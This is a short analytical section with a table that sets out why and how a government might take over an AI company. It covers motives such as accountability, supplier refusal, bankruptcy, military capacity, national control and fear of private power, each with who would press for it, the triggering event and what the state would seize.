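### Who would press for a takeover

In 2026 the American government blacklisted an AI company, restricted its exports and planned to hire others to carry out cyberattacks, but none of this was a takeover. The triggers below are therefore predictions based on the history and that year's disputes. More than one motive could apply at once, since a bankrupt laboratory might also be the only supplier of a system the military needed.

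| Motive | Who would press for a takeover | What event would trigger it | What the state would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Foreign governments, and diplomats at home who had to answer them | A serious attack on another country that regulation had failed to prevent | Exclusive control of the dangerous capabilities, or the power to shut them down |
| A supplier's refusal | Defence and intelligence officials | Every capable supplier refuses a use that officials consider essential | A copy of the weights, and the staff and computers to run it |
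| Cost | Creditors, and public agencies that depend on the company | The company runs out of money | The company itself, including its data centres and debts |
| Military capacity | Commanders who already run AI systems | A supplier becomes unreliable once the military can do the work itself | Development and production for military systems |
| National control | Governments that depend on foreign companies | A foreign company or government cuts off access | Data centres on its territory, and a national model to run in them |
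| Fear of private power | Legislators, police and the armed forces | A company defies its own government or uses force against it | The company's weapons, robots and factories |
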